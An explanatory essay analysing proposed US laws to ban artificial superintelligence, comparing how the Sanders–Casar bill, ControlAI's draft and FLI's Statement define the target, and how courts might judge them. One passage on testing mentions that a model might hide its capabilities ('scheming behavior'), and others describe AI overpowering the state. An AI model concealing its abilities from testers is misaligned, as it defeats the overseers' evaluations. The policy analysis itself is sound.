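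The bill's supporters could also accept that it covers existing models and still defend it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Anyone who believes that may prefer a ban that covers too much to one that covers too little. The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the ban because it expects more capable AI to speed up medicine and lower costs, and more precise wording wouldn't settle that disagreement.

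Whether the bill would ban AGI depends on which wording we use. AGI by definition matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the September summary covers it. The reported text of the bill is less clear because "humans" could mean specialists or average adults, and an AGI that only matched specialists would still be far better than an average adult at most kinds of specialist work. Sanders described the target to the Associated Press as AI that becomes "smarter than human beings", which has the same ambiguity. A voter who wants AGI but not superintelligence can't tell from these words whether to support the ban.

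### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement's call for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

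The prohibition could therefore end, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Only the pause on other advanced AI is temporary. The Statement also sets a much higher threshold. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. An expert-level AGI wouldn't meet it. Because of these differences, someone could consistently sign the Statement and oppose S. 5493.

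The Statement leaves much undecided, including how much consensus counts as "broad" and how much public support counts as "strong". That is less of a fault in a petition than in a criminal law. People who would set different thresholds can all sign the Statement, because nobody will be convicted under it.

### The same word for a product and a crime

On 22 September 2026, President Trump said he would rather call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reports. He added that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was well ahead of China. Company chiefs had also been using the word with investors, as Mark Zuckerberg did on Meta's earnings call in July 2025. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced the day after Trump's remarks used the same word for something they wanted to punish with prison.

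The new name wouldn't change what the bills ban, because a court uses the definition in the law. But a company's choice of words could matter as evidence. Under ControlAI's draft, one form of the offence is intentional work designed to develop a superintelligence, so a prosecutor could show the jury a company's announcement that it is building one. The company could reply that it meant a helpful assistant or, in Microsoft's case, a system for diagnosing illness, and the jury might well believe it, given how companies use the word.

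### Does defining by consequence avoid the vagueness?

Under ControlAI's draft and the second half of the Sanders–Casar definition, a court needs a forecast of whether the system could overpower the state. Nobody has to decide how much each ability is worth or which humans to compare the system with, which are two of the hardest problems with comparing intelligence.

A forecast is either right or wrong, unlike a choice between two minimum-wage laws, which depends on how people weigh pay against jobs. People who disagree about a forecast can collect evidence by having the model attack copies of real networks or try to persuade volunteers. But testers can try only parts of the task, because no government can let an AI attempt a real coup. A system that passes each part separately might still fail against people who are fighting back.

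The forecast also depends on facts outside the system, such as what it can connect to and how good the defences are. Suppose a model could seriously damage national security only by exploiting one flaw in a military network. Once the army fixes the flaw, the model may no longer count as a superintelligence, although its weights haven't changed. The developer might never learn it had broken the law, because the army would keep the flaw secret. A comparison with human performance is vague too, but a developer can at least make it using public information.

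A model might also hide what it can do. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes this in its definition of "scheming behavior", and its programme would try to get around a model's safeguards with attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a system without the developer watching, which would make it harder to prepare the model for the test. These testing provisions matter more for a definition based on consequences than for a threshold based on computing power, because a low score is reassuring only if the test would have revealed a dangerous ability.

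The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), when it struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a serious potential risk of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was, which the Court found too vague. It didn't object in general to laws that require a jury to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. By that reasoning, a jury could probably consider whether a particular model, with its test results in evidence, was able to disempower humanity. Deciding whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence is closer to the kind of guessing the Court rejected, although the bill's list of six characteristics makes it less open-ended.

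Precursor skills are easier to test because they concern what a model can do now, but they also cover a lot of useful work. The ability that lets AI find and patch security flaws in Linux, for example, can also help an attacker break in. Under ControlAI's draft, intending the work to be beneficial is no defence. A company that trained a model to find flaws in order to fix them would have to convince the court that it hadn't designed the training to improve the model's ability to attack.
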